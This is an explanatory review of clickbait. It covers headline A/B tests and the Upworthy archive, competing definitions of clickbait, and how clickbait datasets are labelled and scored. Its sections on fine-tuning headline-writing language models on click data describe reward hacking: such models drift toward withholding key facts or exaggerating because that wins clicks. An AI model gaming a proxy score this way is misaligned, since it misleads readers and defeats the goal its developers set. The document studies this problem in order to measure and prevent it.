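# Clickbait in text generated to win clicks: definition, measurement, detection and prevention

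## Headlines, click tests and machine-written text

Clickbait is a headline or teaser that sacrifices informing the reader to get clicks. For years editors wrote it themselves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write headlines too, and firms train them on records of which headlines readers clicked. Models trained this way tend to drift towards clickbait, even when nobody asks for it.

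### What a headline is for

A news headline is meant to sum up the story and draw the reader in. These aims conflict, since a good summary leaves less reason to open the story. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on teaching people to recognise clickbait, cites an estimate that only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline. The rest learn almost nothing about the story if the headline omits the main fact.

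In print the conflict was fairly mild, because a reader who bought the newspaper had already paid for every article in it. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) describes how the web changed this. Individual articles now compete for attention, as whole issues used to, and publishers can count the clicks on each one. A publisher funded by advertising earns money when someone loads a page with adverts on it, and a reader who learns enough from the headline doesn't load the page. Some freelance journalists are also paid by the click.

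### Click tests and the Upworthy archive

Publishers run A/B tests to find out which wording wins more clicks. An editor writes two or more headlines for one article, the website shows each visitor one of them at random, and software counts the clicks. A headline's click-through rate is its clicks divided by its impressions, the number of times the site showed it. Because visitors are assigned headlines at random and every headline leads to the same article, a difference in click-through rate can come only from the wording or from luck, as long as the picture also stays the same.

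Chance can produce large differences in click rates between headlines. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) compares two headlines about the death penalty. "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions, a rate of 0.63%. A rival that mentioned the execution of innocent people and ended with "But This?" got 26 clicks from 2,974 impressions, or 0.87%. Sudhir credits the framing with a 38% gain, but the difference is only seven clicks. If the two headlines were equally attractive, chance would still produce a gap this wide in roughly a quarter of such tests.

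Both headlines come from Upworthy, a US website started in 2012 to bring "stuff that matters" to large audiences. Its staff tested every article before publishing it widely. At the time, Facebook ranked posts higher if they drew many clicks. According to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021), by the end of 2013 Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream US media combined.

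Upworthy's writers combined a headline, an image and sometimes a line of description into what the company called a package. A typical test compared about five packages. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped the test when they judged they had seen enough, and chose a package to publish, though not always the best performer. In 2017 Upworthy merged with Good Worldwide, which shared the records with Matias and colleagues. Their public archive holds 32,487 experiments with 150,817 packages, from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015. Upworthy showed those packages about 538 million times and collected about 8.2 million clicks, a click rate of 1.5%.

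Much of the research on headlines and clicks uses this archive, because companies rarely share such records with outsiders. Some of its tests varied the picture, so they are of little use for studying wording. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on choosing headlines with the help of a language model, excludes those tests, leaving 17,681 headline tests. The archive covers a single publisher whose readers came mostly from social media, and according to the Upworthy Research Archive's website, 22% of the tests have problems with their random assignment. The archive gives only the total impressions and clicks for each package, with no data on who clicked or what they did next.

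### How online headlines changed

Many publishers copied Upworthy's style. In March 2015 its co-founder Peter Koechley apologised for the company's success, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen studied how far news headlines in general had shifted toward that style.

They gathered about 40 million headlines in English. About 9 million came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Times of India* and ABC News Australia and covered roughly the two decades from 2000. Another 30 million came from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010. They used Upworthy's headlines and the titles of scientific preprints as opposite extremes for comparison. Software then recorded each headline's length, grammatical form and positive or negative tone, and whether it contained certain kinds of word.

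On most of these measures, news headlines became less like preprint titles and more like Upworthy headlines. They grew by about a quarter of a word a year, which would add five words over twenty years. More of them contained a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why". Negative headlines became more common and positive ones rarer, while the reverse happened in preprint titles. Traditional noun-phrase headlines, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers" from *The New York Times*, became less common. In 2000 they made up about half of that newspaper's headlines. Full sentences partly replaced them, although in the larger collection this trend is clear only among the outlets that were sampled steadily.

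An Upworthy headline from the same study is an example of the newer style. The headline starts with a group of women who had a hypothesis about sexism, and continues: "Then They Made A Bunch Of Pies To Prove It." The reader does not learn what the hypothesis was or how pies could prove it. Researchers call this a curiosity gap, the distance between what the reader learns from a headline and what it makes the reader want to know. Pronouns and question words help create this gap, because a writer can put "she" or "this" where a traditional headline would use a name.

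Tabloids did not drive the trend. Nickl and colleagues found little difference between outlets in the top reliability band of a media-rating chart and outlets in the band below, though they left out the chart's two lowest bands. Negative headlines and headlines written as full sentences spread more in right-leaning outlets than elsewhere.

These changes are consistent with twenty years of chasing clicks, but the study cannot establish that as the cause, because calendar year is the only explanatory variable in its statistical models and much else changed over the same years. Online headlines have room for extra words, headline writers imitate one another, and written English may simply have become more informal. Nickl and colleagues cite earlier research in which journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer without any effect on the click-through rate. None of the measured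 features is clickbait by itself, since a long headline with a verb and a pronoun can be informative.

### How a language model writes a headline

A language model writes a headline one word or word fragment at a time. Given the article and an instruction to write a headline, it computes the probability that each word or fragment in its vocabulary comes next. It adds one of the likelier candidates to the text and repeats the calculation until the headline is complete. The probabilities come from training on a vast amount of text, during which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next.

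Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two relevant kinds. The simpler kind uses only good examples, and training raises the probability of each word in them. A publisher could do this with winning headlines alone. The other kind uses pairs of texts that answer the same request, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then pushes the model towards whole texts like the chosen one and away from texts like the rejected one.

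An A/B test produces such pairs without the publisher having to pay anyone to judge them. The headline with the higher click-through rate is the chosen text, and the other is the rejected text. Sudhir describes training on these pairs as the standard solution for marketing teams, who find that just asking a model for engaging headlines does not usually work. According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, a paper about this sort of training, firms increasingly use it for email subject lines and advertisements too.

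Developers can use the pairs to train the headline writer in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts it on the pairs themselves. The older method first trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for readers by giving each text a single score. This training adjusts the reward model so that it scores the winning headline in each pair above the losing one. It can then score headlines that no reader has seen. The headline writer produces candidates, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring headlines more probable. This can continue for thousands of rounds without any readers. Both methods normally include some restraint that keeps the new model near the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training.

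Fine-tuned models can predict clicks fairly well. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) took pairs of Upworthy headlines that had run with the same image and opening paragraph, and kept only pairs whose click-through rates differed by a statistically significant margin. They asked a small model, with 8 billion parameters, which headline in each pair it would click. It picked the headline with the higher click-through rate in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger commercial model, was right in 72.1%. After fine-tuning on clicks from earlier Upworthy tests, the small model reached 86.5%.

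That last figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because about a third of the later experiments contained no pair distinct enough to include. When the fine-tuned model had to pick the best headline from a full set, which averaged about four, it succeeded 46.1% of the time. Still, the clicks clearly contain information that the small model lacked. For instance, headlines with a question mark tended to get fewer clicks than competing headlines without one, but the small model tended to pick the questions until it was trained on clicks.

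One of the pairs also hints at the danger, because the winning headline leaves out the name that the losing one gives. "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a click-through rate of 0.27%, while "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had 1.20%. A single pair proves nothing about headlines in general, and these two differ in other ways, including the question mark. But a model fitted to the clicks will give higher scores to whatever features won them, including withholding a name if that wins clicks.

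### Reward hacking

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something its designers want but cannot measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the goal behind it. In their account, the score and the real quality of the text rise together early in training. Further training pushes the model towards unusual texts that were rare in the reward model's own training data. For these texts, the score depends mostly on surface features that used to accompany good texts, such as length and an authoritative tone in chatbots. Training increases these features because they are easier to produce than better content.

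Lambert ties reward hacking to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." He distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward does get better at earning the score, even on new examples, so a developer who only checks whether the predicted click-through rate holds up on new articles may see nothing wrong. DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model, because the proxy is built into the preference pairs it trains on.

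Readers decide whether to click based on the headline and picture, before they see the article, so a click doesn't measure whether the article matches the headline. A disappointed reader's click counts as much as a satisfied reader's. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes the same fault in recommender systems, the programs that select which articles or videos to show people. A recommender trained to predict clicks relies on titles and cover images and neglects the content, because the titles and covers caused the clicks. Ratings after the click would help, but few users leave any. A/B tests do not fix this, partly because they make the comparison fair by linking every headline to the same article. A headline that oversells the article therefore competes equally with an accurate one, with no penalty for overselling.

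## What counts as clickbait

Researchers disagree about what counts as clickbait. According to *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025), Jácobo-Morales and Marino-Jiménez compiled 165 studies in 2024 and identified 11 key properties of clickbait. Some describe the text, such as a sensational or informal style. Others describe its effect on readers, its honesty, or the publisher's aim of maximising clicks. A headline can easily have one of these properties without the others.

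Four headlines for one imaginary article make the disagreements easier to see. The article reports that a town council has voted to close its old swimming pool in March. It gives three reasons: repairs would cost £2 million, only about 40 people a day swim there, and a newer pool is two miles away.

- "What the council just decided about the old pool" is true but leaves out the decision.
- "Catastrophe for families as council votes to close the old pool in March" gives the decision and exaggerates its importance.
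- "Three reasons the council is closing the old pool in March" is an honest list headline.
- "Council votes to repair the old pool" is dull and false.

### Origin, intention, effect and perception

In *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018) first considered defining clickbait by its properties. After reviewing thousands of examples, they described it as withholding crucial information and as emotional, sensational, condescending, inflammatory or know-it-all, in any combination. But none of these properties seemed strictly necessary, and the list was probably incomplete, so they wrote four other definitions. Each concerns the teaser (the short text, often with a picture, that advertises a linked article).

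- Emergence: clickbait is the result of optimising teasers to maximise click-through.
- Intention: clickbait is teasers whose authors want to lure as many people as possible to a web page, whoever the content is for.
- Effects: clickbait is teasers that manipulate readers into clicking.
- Perception: clickbait is teasers that at least some readers perceive as bait.

The emergence definition covers every headline whose wording came from click tests, including informative ones. "Three reasons the council is closing the old pool in March" would be clickbait if it won such a test, but not if an editor who had never seen a click count wrote the same words. The definition also covers everything written by a generator trained on clicks, so a developer could not use it to tell the generator's better headlines from its worse ones.

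Intention is closer to the ordinary meaning of "bait", but outsiders can rarely establish it. Journalists who work with click figures every day told Potthast and colleagues that they liked watching an article spread and being able to fix a weak teaser. But their department heads could see the same figures, so a writer may produce clickbait under pressure. Potthast and colleagues consider malicious intent virtually impossible to prove. Intention is even harder to establish when a headline is generated, because it isn't obvious whose intention should count.

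To apply the effects definition, a researcher needs data on readers and a way to tell manipulation from interest, since either can produce a high click-through rate.

Potthast and colleagues based their labels on how readers perceived each teaser, since researchers can simply ask them. They admit that this misses clickbait that works on people without their noticing. Partly for this reason, they had several people judge each teaser, which helps only if some of them notice the bait.

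*The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018), a report on a contest between clickbait detectors, defines clickbait more briefly, as messages designed above all to entice readers into clicking, "at the expense of informativeness and objectiveness". The aim is as hard to prove as before, but anyone with the headline and the article can judge how informative and objective the headline is.

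### Wording

Other researchers look for typical words and constructions. *The Linguistic and Typological Features of Clickbait in YouTube Video Titles* (Kemm, 2022) collects twelve features that earlier work had linked to clickbait headlines, including pronouns, superlatives, numbers, capital letters, questions and forward reference (pointing to something the headline doesn't disclose). Kemm compared 1,000 titles from ten YouTube channels associated with clickbait with 1,000 from ten other channels. Ten of the twelve features were at least partly indicative of the clickbait channels. Questions depended more on subject and were most common on science and technology channels, and shortened word forms showed no significant difference. Because Kemm sorted the titles by channel, the results describe how those channels write titles and can't show that any particular title is clickbait.

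Wording is useful evidence of clickbait, even if it is a poor definition, because a program can check it easily. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) describe Facebook's use of this evidence in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*. Its staff categorised tens of thousands of headlines using two criteria. The first was whether the headline withholds information that readers need to understand what the article is about, as in "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…". The second was whether it exaggerates the article and so creates misleading expectations, as in "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", when apples are bad only for people who eat too many every day. Either criterion was apparently enough, since each example illustrates one. Software then searched for phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines and not used in the others.

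### Withheld information and the curiosity gap

Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, use only the first of Facebook's criteria. They define clickbait as a technique for writing headlines and teasers that "deliberately omit part of the information" to make readers curious and get them to click. They dropped "deliberately" when they labelled a collection of Spanish-language news tweets, because a labeller can't see what the writer intended. They looked for missing information that was not obvious from context and would make a reader want to click.

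Whether a headline that leaves something out is clickbait depends largely on what the publication's readers already know. "New York Governor Andrew Cuomo resigns amid the sexual harassment scandal" is not clickbait, because everyone it was aimed at knew which scandal it meant, but a headline about an unspecified Trump family scandal is. Mordecki and colleagues accepted a June 2020 headline about an unnamed golfer who caught coronavirus during a tournament, because the first such case was news in itself. By November, matches went ahead despite infections, so the news in a similar headline about Real Madrid was which player would miss the game, and leaving out the name made it clickbait. A detector that uses only the words of a headline would struggle to tell these two apart.

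The definition is also broader than it seems. Mordecki and colleagues count "Africa eradicates polio: How it achieved this historic milestone" as clickbait, although the headline states the main fact and the article answers the "how" well. By that standard, the headline promising three reasons for closing the pool probably counts too.

Their definition rests on the economist George Loewenstein's theory of curiosity. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge. *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge* (Golman and Loewenstein, 2014) defines this gap more exactly. A person may know the answer to a question, be aware of the question but unsure of the answer, or never have thought of the question. Only the second state is an information gap. Most people in the town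 are not wondering about the pool until they see the headline "What the council just decided about the old pool", which gives them a question with several possible answers.

The theory implies that a curiosity headline has to tell readers enough to raise a particular question, but not enough to answer it. Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* gives examples of headlines that tell readers too little or too much. A headline in Portuguese leaves too big a gap, since most of the magazine's readers presumably can't read it, while "One Fact Is That Manatees Live in Florida" leaves too small a gap. In the pool example, "What the council just decided" would interest few people. Adding "about the old pool" raises a question, and adding that the pool will close mostly answers it.

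Curiosity also depends on how much attention a question gets. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021), which presents a later version of the theory, proposes that attention rises with a question's importance and salience. Importance is how much better or worse the person would feel depending on the answer, and salience is how strongly the situation brings the question to mind. Five online experiments with 2,361 participants supported both predictions. People were keener to get an answer, such as the solution to a riddle, when it seemed more important or when the question was fresher. This may explain why exaggeration and withholding so often appear together, since a writer who makes the missing fact sound important makes the reader want to know it more.

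Loewenstein's theory of curiosity is a weak basis for telling clickbait from other headlines. Potthast and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that nobody had shown scientifically that the theory explains clickbait. Informative headlines also make readers curious, since a reader who learns that the pool will close may well wonder why. Telling the two apart therefore requires judging which facts the headline should have included.

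### Broken promises

Some definitions depend on what the article delivers. Kemm quotes a 2017 definition by Rony and colleagues, who describe clickbait as content whose headline uses writing formulas and linguistic techniques to trick readers into clicking, "but does not deliver on promises". Kemm also quotes Scott, who requires only that the content offer "very little reward" for the click. Kemm finds both deceptive intent and the exploitation of curiosity in all nine definitions collected, and counts a YouTube title as clickbait only if it has some of each.

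*SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* counts headlines as clickbait whether or not they deceive. Its example of a deceptive headline, "The Tragic Real-Life Story of Tom Hanks", leads to a rambling piece about the actor's unsuccessful projects and childhood family problems. A non-deceptive one begins "He loves Beatles, menthol cigs", and the article reveals that "he" is Kim Jong-un. Mordecki and colleagues give a plainer example of the non-deceptive kind, a headline inviting readers to find out the day's price of the unofficial dollar in Argentina. The article gives the price as 145 pesos, which would have fitted in the headline.

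If clickbait is defined only by broken promises, a headline can withhold anything without counting as clickbait, as long as the article supplies it. Reader disappointment is also an unreliable test of whether the article kept the promise. Loewenstein notes that satisfying curiosity tends to be disappointing, so readers may feel let down by an article that told them exactly what they clicked to learn.

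The table applies each definition to the pool headlines. The perception verdicts are guesses, because settling them would mean asking readers.

| Definition | "What the council just decided…" | "Catastrophe for families…" | "Three reasons…" | "Council votes to repair…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence (Potthast and colleagues) | Only if optimised for clicks | Only if optimised for clicks | Only if optimised for clicks | Only if optimised for clicks |
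| Intention (Potthast and colleagues) | Depends on the author | Depends on the author | Depends on the author | Depends on the author |
| Effects (Potthast and colleagues) | Needs reader data | Needs reader data | Needs reader data | Needs reader data |
| Perception (Potthast and colleagues) | Probably | Probably | For some readers | Unlikely |
| Clicks at the expense of information (Potthast and Hagen) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
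| Typical wording (Kemm's list) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withholding or exaggeration (Peysakhovich and Hendrix) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Withheld information (Mordecki and colleagues) | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Broken promise (Rony and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Only if falsehood is enough |

The false headline is hard to classify under the broken-promise definition. It breaks its promise, because a reader who opens the article expecting news of repairs won't find any, but it uses none of the writing formulas that Rony and colleagues also require. The list headline is a bigger problem in practice, because a wording test would flag it for containing a number even though the reader loses nothing.

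### Sensationalism, rage bait and false news

Sensationalism means presenting news so as to shock or excite. *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media?* (2017) treats clickbait as a form of sensationalism, on the grounds that arousing a curiosity gap is what creates sensationalism in journalism. Mordecki and colleagues separate the two, because for them clickbait depends only on how a publisher presents a story. "Video: Crocodile ate two sharks on an australian beach" is startling but omits nothing important, so it isn't clickbait. A headline asking what was in the resignation letter of Evo Morales, the former Bolivian president, is clickbait even though its subject is serious.

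Withholding and sensationalism overlap when an adjective hints at information the headline leaves out, as when it calls a space hurricane "spectacular" without explaining why. The distinction still helps people who repair headlines, because they can fix withholding by adding the missing fact and sensationalism by toning down the language.

*Emotion Sells*, by Shin, DeFelice and Kim, counts both rage bait and information bait as clickbait. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That’s the Point* describes their study of 568 Facebook headlines from 95 US news outlets, largely about controversial subjects such as COVID-19 vaccines and employment. The researchers classified a headline as rage bait if it used mockery, insults or other emotionally charged language to provoke anger and drive reactions, and as information bait if it withheld key details so that curious readers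 would click for answers. About 18% of the headlines were rage bait and 14% were information bait.

Rage bait posts were nearly three times as likely to be shared as posts without clickbait, and drew more comments and angry reactions. Information bait drew fewer likes, shares and comments. One information bait headline, from a parent who had enrolled young children in a vaccine trial, ended "Here's what happened." Digital-born and conservative outlets used more rage bait than traditional and liberal ones, but their use of information bait did not differ significantly.

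Shin and colleagues counted public reactions, so these figures don't show that anger wins more clicks than curiosity. People can share a headline in anger without opening the article, or click out of curiosity without reacting publicly. The headlines also belonged to different stories. One rage bait example blamed a mother's death on a government vaccine mandate, a claim that would anger many people in almost any wording. That headline withholds little, so the omission definition would not count it as clickbait. The difference between reactions and clicks affects which training data a developer should choose, because a generator rewarded for shares may learn a different kind of bait from one rewarded for clicks.

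Clickbait is also distinct from false news, though some researchers merge the two. *Trust, Media Credibility, Social Ties, and the Intention to Share* defines clickbait as "fake web content" that attracts readers with deceptive, shocking or impossible headlines. That definition excludes the Kim Jong-un headline and most others that merely withhold information. A headline that agrees with its article is faithful, even if the article is wrong. If the pool article wrongly reported a vote for repairs, "Council votes to repair the old pool" would be faithful but false.

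Exaggerated headlines are often partly true. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* examines one from *Cosmopolitan*, "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". The word "scary" exaggerated a real finding, a modest increase in skin cancer among people who drank more white wine than other kinds of alcohol.

### Clickbait as a matter of degree

Most of these definitions sort headlines into two groups. Potthast and Hagen think this is a mistake because teasers are meant to attract readers, so every message with a link baits clicks to some extent. They consider it subjective whether the baiting goes too far, so they asked people how heavily each message used clickbait techniques rather than whether it was clickbait. One publisher quoted in Digiday's *Many many ways publishers define clickbait* went further and accepted that everything is clickbait,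 since an online publisher's job is to get people to click.

Potthast and Hagen illustrate the scale with four tweets. The lowest-scoring one reports that the number of illegal immigrants in the US had fallen to its lowest level in a decade. The text of the next one leaves out more, but its picture supplies much of the missing information. Changing a tweet's picture can therefore change its clickbait strength, meaning its score on such a scale, even if the words stay the same.

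A graded scale avoids forcing a verdict on borderline headlines, but somebody still has to set a threshold, because a publisher must accept or reject each headline and a social network must decide which posts to demote. An average score can also hide disagreement, since a middling score may mean that all readers found the headline mildly baiting or that some found it baiting and others didn't.

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) extend the same idea in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*. They argue that clickbait arises when legitimate ways of attracting readers are amplified out of proportion. They list ten devices and give each an acceptable and a clickbait use. For example, a headline can disclose only part of a story if it keeps the central fact, but withholding essential facts is clickbait. Emphasis becomes clickbait when it overstates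 the importance of the event rather than matching it. By this account, the first two pool headlines are clickbait and the list headline is acceptable. The false headline amplifies nothing, so it presumably falls outside the definition.

The proposal doesn't define where proportion ends. Aperstein and colleagues leave comparison with human judgements and editorial standards to future work. Their training data can't be used to locate the boundary either, because it contains only the two ends of the scale: neutral headlines from Reuters, and clickbait versions by a language model instructed to overdo up to three of the devices. The labels for individual devices record what the model was told to do, which may not be what it did. When asked to withhold details from a headline about the US debt limit, the model produced one about a "shocking delay", which is closer to exaggeration.

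Some clickbait devices are also probably not just stronger forms of acceptable ones. Emphasis comes in degrees, but their clickbait use of a question includes implying a false premise, which remains false however mildly the question is worded.

### Choosing a definition for the job

Readers' perception is the natural basis for a detector meant to predict what readers will resent, measured as a graded score averaged over several people. This score can reflect both exaggeration and withheld information without a rule for every case. A team that needs different labellers to agree may do better with Mordecki and colleagues' test for missing information, on which their own labellers agreed unusually well. That team would need a second test for exaggeration, which Mordecki and colleagues deliberately left out.

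An editor can read the article and needs a rule that works before readers see the headline. Facebook's two criteria adapt well to this. The editor can check whether the headline gives the main fact and whether the article supports everything the headline implies. Neither check requires guessing the writer's motives or banning numbers and question marks. "Three reasons the council is closing the old pool in March" passes both checks. For the same article, "Council votes to repair the old pool" fails the second, and an editor would want to stop it whether or not it counts as clickbait.

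A training objective needs more care, because training will exploit whatever the definition misses. If developers penalise typical clickbait wording, the generator can learn to withhold the main fact in plain language. If they penalise how strongly readers perceive a headline as clickbait, training may favour bait that readers don't notice, the weakness Potthast and colleagues acknowledged in the perception definition. Measures that compare the headline with the article are harder to satisfy by changing style alone. They should cover both how much essential information the headline omits and how faithful it is to the article, with a minimum standard for each. If developers average the two, "What the council just decided about the old pool" could score well enough on accuracy to make up for leaving out the decision.

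## Labelling headlines by how much they bait

People have to judge a collection of headlines before anyone can train or test a clickbait detector. The labels depend on which headlines the researchers collect, what they tell the judges, what scale they use, how many people they ask and how they combine the answers. The best-documented collection is the Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017, which Potthast and colleagues built from 38,517 tweets by 27 news publishers. Five people judged each tweet on a four-point scale.

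### Choosing the headlines

Potthast and colleagues selected the English-language news publishers with the most retweets in October 2016, so *The New York Times* and the BBC appear alongside BuzzFeed and Breitbart. From December 2016 to April 2017 they recorded these publishers' tweets, kept only those with exactly one link and no video, and archived the linked articles. That left 459,541 tweets. They sampled at most ten per publisher per day so that the busiest accounts would not dominate.

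The long collection period fixed a flaw in their previous corpus, whose 2,992 tweets all came from a single week. A detector trained on one week's news can learn to treat that week's subjects as signs of clickbait.

The researchers did not select tweets for being clickbait, so the sample also gives an idea of how common clickbait was. Webis, the research group that publishes the corpus, counts 9,276 tweets (24%) that most judges considered clickbait. Breitbart and BuzzFeed posted far more clickbait than the other outlets, and television networks were among those that posted the least.

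### Instructions and scale

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they earned one cent per tweet. Potthast and colleagues thought their formal definitions of clickbait were unsuitable for laypeople, so they quoted everyday ones from sources such as Facebook and Wikipedia and added two examples of clickbait and two of ordinary tweets. In trial runs, workers often marked gossip as clickbait and overlooked pictures that supplied missing information, so the researchers added a warning about each. They also tried asking workers to mark the words that influenced their judgement, but this took much longer and did not improve agreement.

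Other trials compared a yes-or-no question with a four-step scale (not, slightly, considerably and heavily clickbaiting). Ten people judged each tweet. With the yes-or-no question, an average of 85% gave the majority answer. With four steps, agreement fell to 63%, but it rose to 84% when the researchers merged the lower two steps and the upper two. The four-step scale can therefore be converted to yes-or-no labels with almost no loss of agreement.

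Gollub, Potthast and colleagues (2017) report in *Clickbait Challenge 2017*, a set of slides by the organisers, that each task in the final design contained ten tweets and two check tweets. All earlier workers had agreed that one check tweet was clickbait and the other was not. These tweets exposed workers who favoured one end of the scale or never used all of it. Potthast and colleagues rejected 35.9% of the work and had other workers redo it. They treated fast work that disagreed with other people's as a sign of carelessness, so they may also have rejected some honest disagreement. The workers who passed this review still often disagreed.

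### Measuring agreement with kappa

An 85% majority sounds like strong agreement, but people answering at random would often agree too, especially if most answers are "no". Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two judges gave the same answer about the same tweet. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if everyone answered at random with the same overall mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

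If 30% of all judgements are "clickbait" and 70% are "not clickbait", two people answering at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. If real pairs agree 73% of the time, kappa is (0.73 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.36.

Potthast and colleagues report the same value, 0.36, for their corpus after merging the four steps into two classes, but only 0.21 on the full scale. The lower figure overstates the disagreement, because Fleiss' kappa treats "not" against "slightly" as being as serious a disagreement as "not" against "heavily". But 0.36 is also low, and crowd workers' carelessness is probably not the main reason, since the trained judges who labelled the previous corpus reached only 0.35.

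With agreement this low, one person's answer is a poor label, but an average of several is much better. The Spearman–Brown formula is a standard way to estimate the reliability of an average. If the workers are interchangeable, it predicts that the share of five workers who put a tweet in the upper half of the scale will correlate with the share among five new workers at 5 × 0.36 / (1 + 4 × 0.36) = 0.74. Even a detector that exactly predicted the share among all workers would correlate with the labels at only about 0.86, the square root of 0.74. When detectors score near that ceiling, small differences between them may reflect only which workers happened to judge each tweet.

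A single tweet's score is also less precise than it looks. If one worker's rating changes by one step, the average changes by 0.07, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.47 is weak evidence that one tweet baits more than another. In training, these random errors partly cancel out over thousands of tweets. They matter more when somebody uses the scores to accept or reject individual headlines.

### Turning five judgements into one label

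The four steps have the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Zhou (2017) explains in *Clickbait Detection in Tweets Using Self-attentive Network* that the published training data give the five judgements for each tweet, along with their mean, median and mode (the most common answer). These summaries can conflict. Suppose a developer counts everything from 0.5 upwards as clickbait. If two workers choose "not" and three choose "considerably", the values are 0, 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the tweet is ordinary by its mean (0.4) but clickbait by its median (2/3). Values of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1 give the opposite result, with a mean of 0.6 and a median of 1/3.

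With five judges, labelling a headline clickbait when its median rating is above 0.5 amounts to a majority vote on whether it belongs in the upper half of the scale. This suits an editor who wants to know whether most readers would call a headline clickbait. The mean also reflects how strongly the judges felt, so it is better for ranking headlines or for rewarding a generator for small improvements.

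Potthast and colleagues classified each tweet by the mode of its five judgements, with the fifth judgement breaking ties. If the judgements arrive in the order 2/3, 2/3, 1, 0, 0, then "not" (0) and "considerably" (2/3) tie, and the tweet is classed as "not" because the fifth worker chose it, even though three of the five chose the upper half of the scale. The contest that Potthast and Hagen ran on this corpus used the mean as the main target and the mode for a secondary score. Zhou trained a detector to predict what share of workers would pick each point on the scale, which avoided the choice between mean and mode because both can be calculated from those shares.

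Later researchers have cut the scale in different ways. In *Click It or Leave It*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) split posts at a median score of 0.5. In *ClickGuard*, Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) list 15,536 clickbait posts in a 22,033-post version of the corpus, although a majority of judges found only 9,276 in the whole corpus. A much lower cut-off or swapped labels would explain the difference, but their description of data preparation gives no cut-off. Accuracy figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though both name the same corpus.

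### When the outlet supplies the label

It takes less work to collect clickbait from outlets known for it and ordinary headlines from outlets with a better reputation. *Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) took its ordinary headlines from Wikinews, a volunteer-written news site with a style guide for headlines, and its clickbait from BuzzFeed, Upworthy, ViralNova, Scoopwhoop and ViralStories. At least three of six volunteers judged each headline from these five sites, and the majority accepted 7,623 of 8,069 as clickbait. The researchers treated the Wikinews headlines as ordinary because of the site's own editorial checks. They drew 7,500 headlines from each group.

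The two groups differ in many ways unrelated to bait. The clickbait headlines averaged ten words and the Wikinews headlines seven. Nearly 22% of the clickbait headlines contained a contraction such as "you'll", compared with 0.6% of the Wikinews headlines. Common grammatical subjects included "dog", "mom" and "girls" in the clickbait and "earthquake", "court" and "president" in Wikinews.

A detector trained on headlines labelled by outlet can learn to separate clickbait from other headlines by recognising each outlet's style and subjects, without checking whether a headline withholds or exaggerates anything. Testing it on headlines from the same outlets won't expose this shortcut, because the shortcut works on them too.

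The shortcut fails when one outlet publishes both kinds of headline. "Council decides future of old pool" doesn't say what the council decided, but it has the clipped style of Wikinews, so a detector trained this way could easily pass it. "You won't be able to swim at the old pool after March" gives the main fact, but the detector might well flag it for its length, its contraction and the word "you".

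Chawla and colleagues still use a 32,000-headline dataset of this type as a benchmark. A version of their detector that used only features such as word types, length and punctuation reached 88% accuracy on it. They take this as evidence that a headline's structure helps to identify clickbait, but the result may equally reflect differences between the outlets' house styles.

Some researchers collect clickbait from web forums that exist to expose it, and ordinary headlines from news forums. Mordecki and colleagues point out that this has the same weakness, because headlines from the two kinds of forum come from different sources and cover different subjects. High agreement between judges doesn't rule the problem out. Potthast and colleagues suspect that agreement was high in earlier datasets partly because the researchers didn't hide the sources or shuffle the headlines before review.

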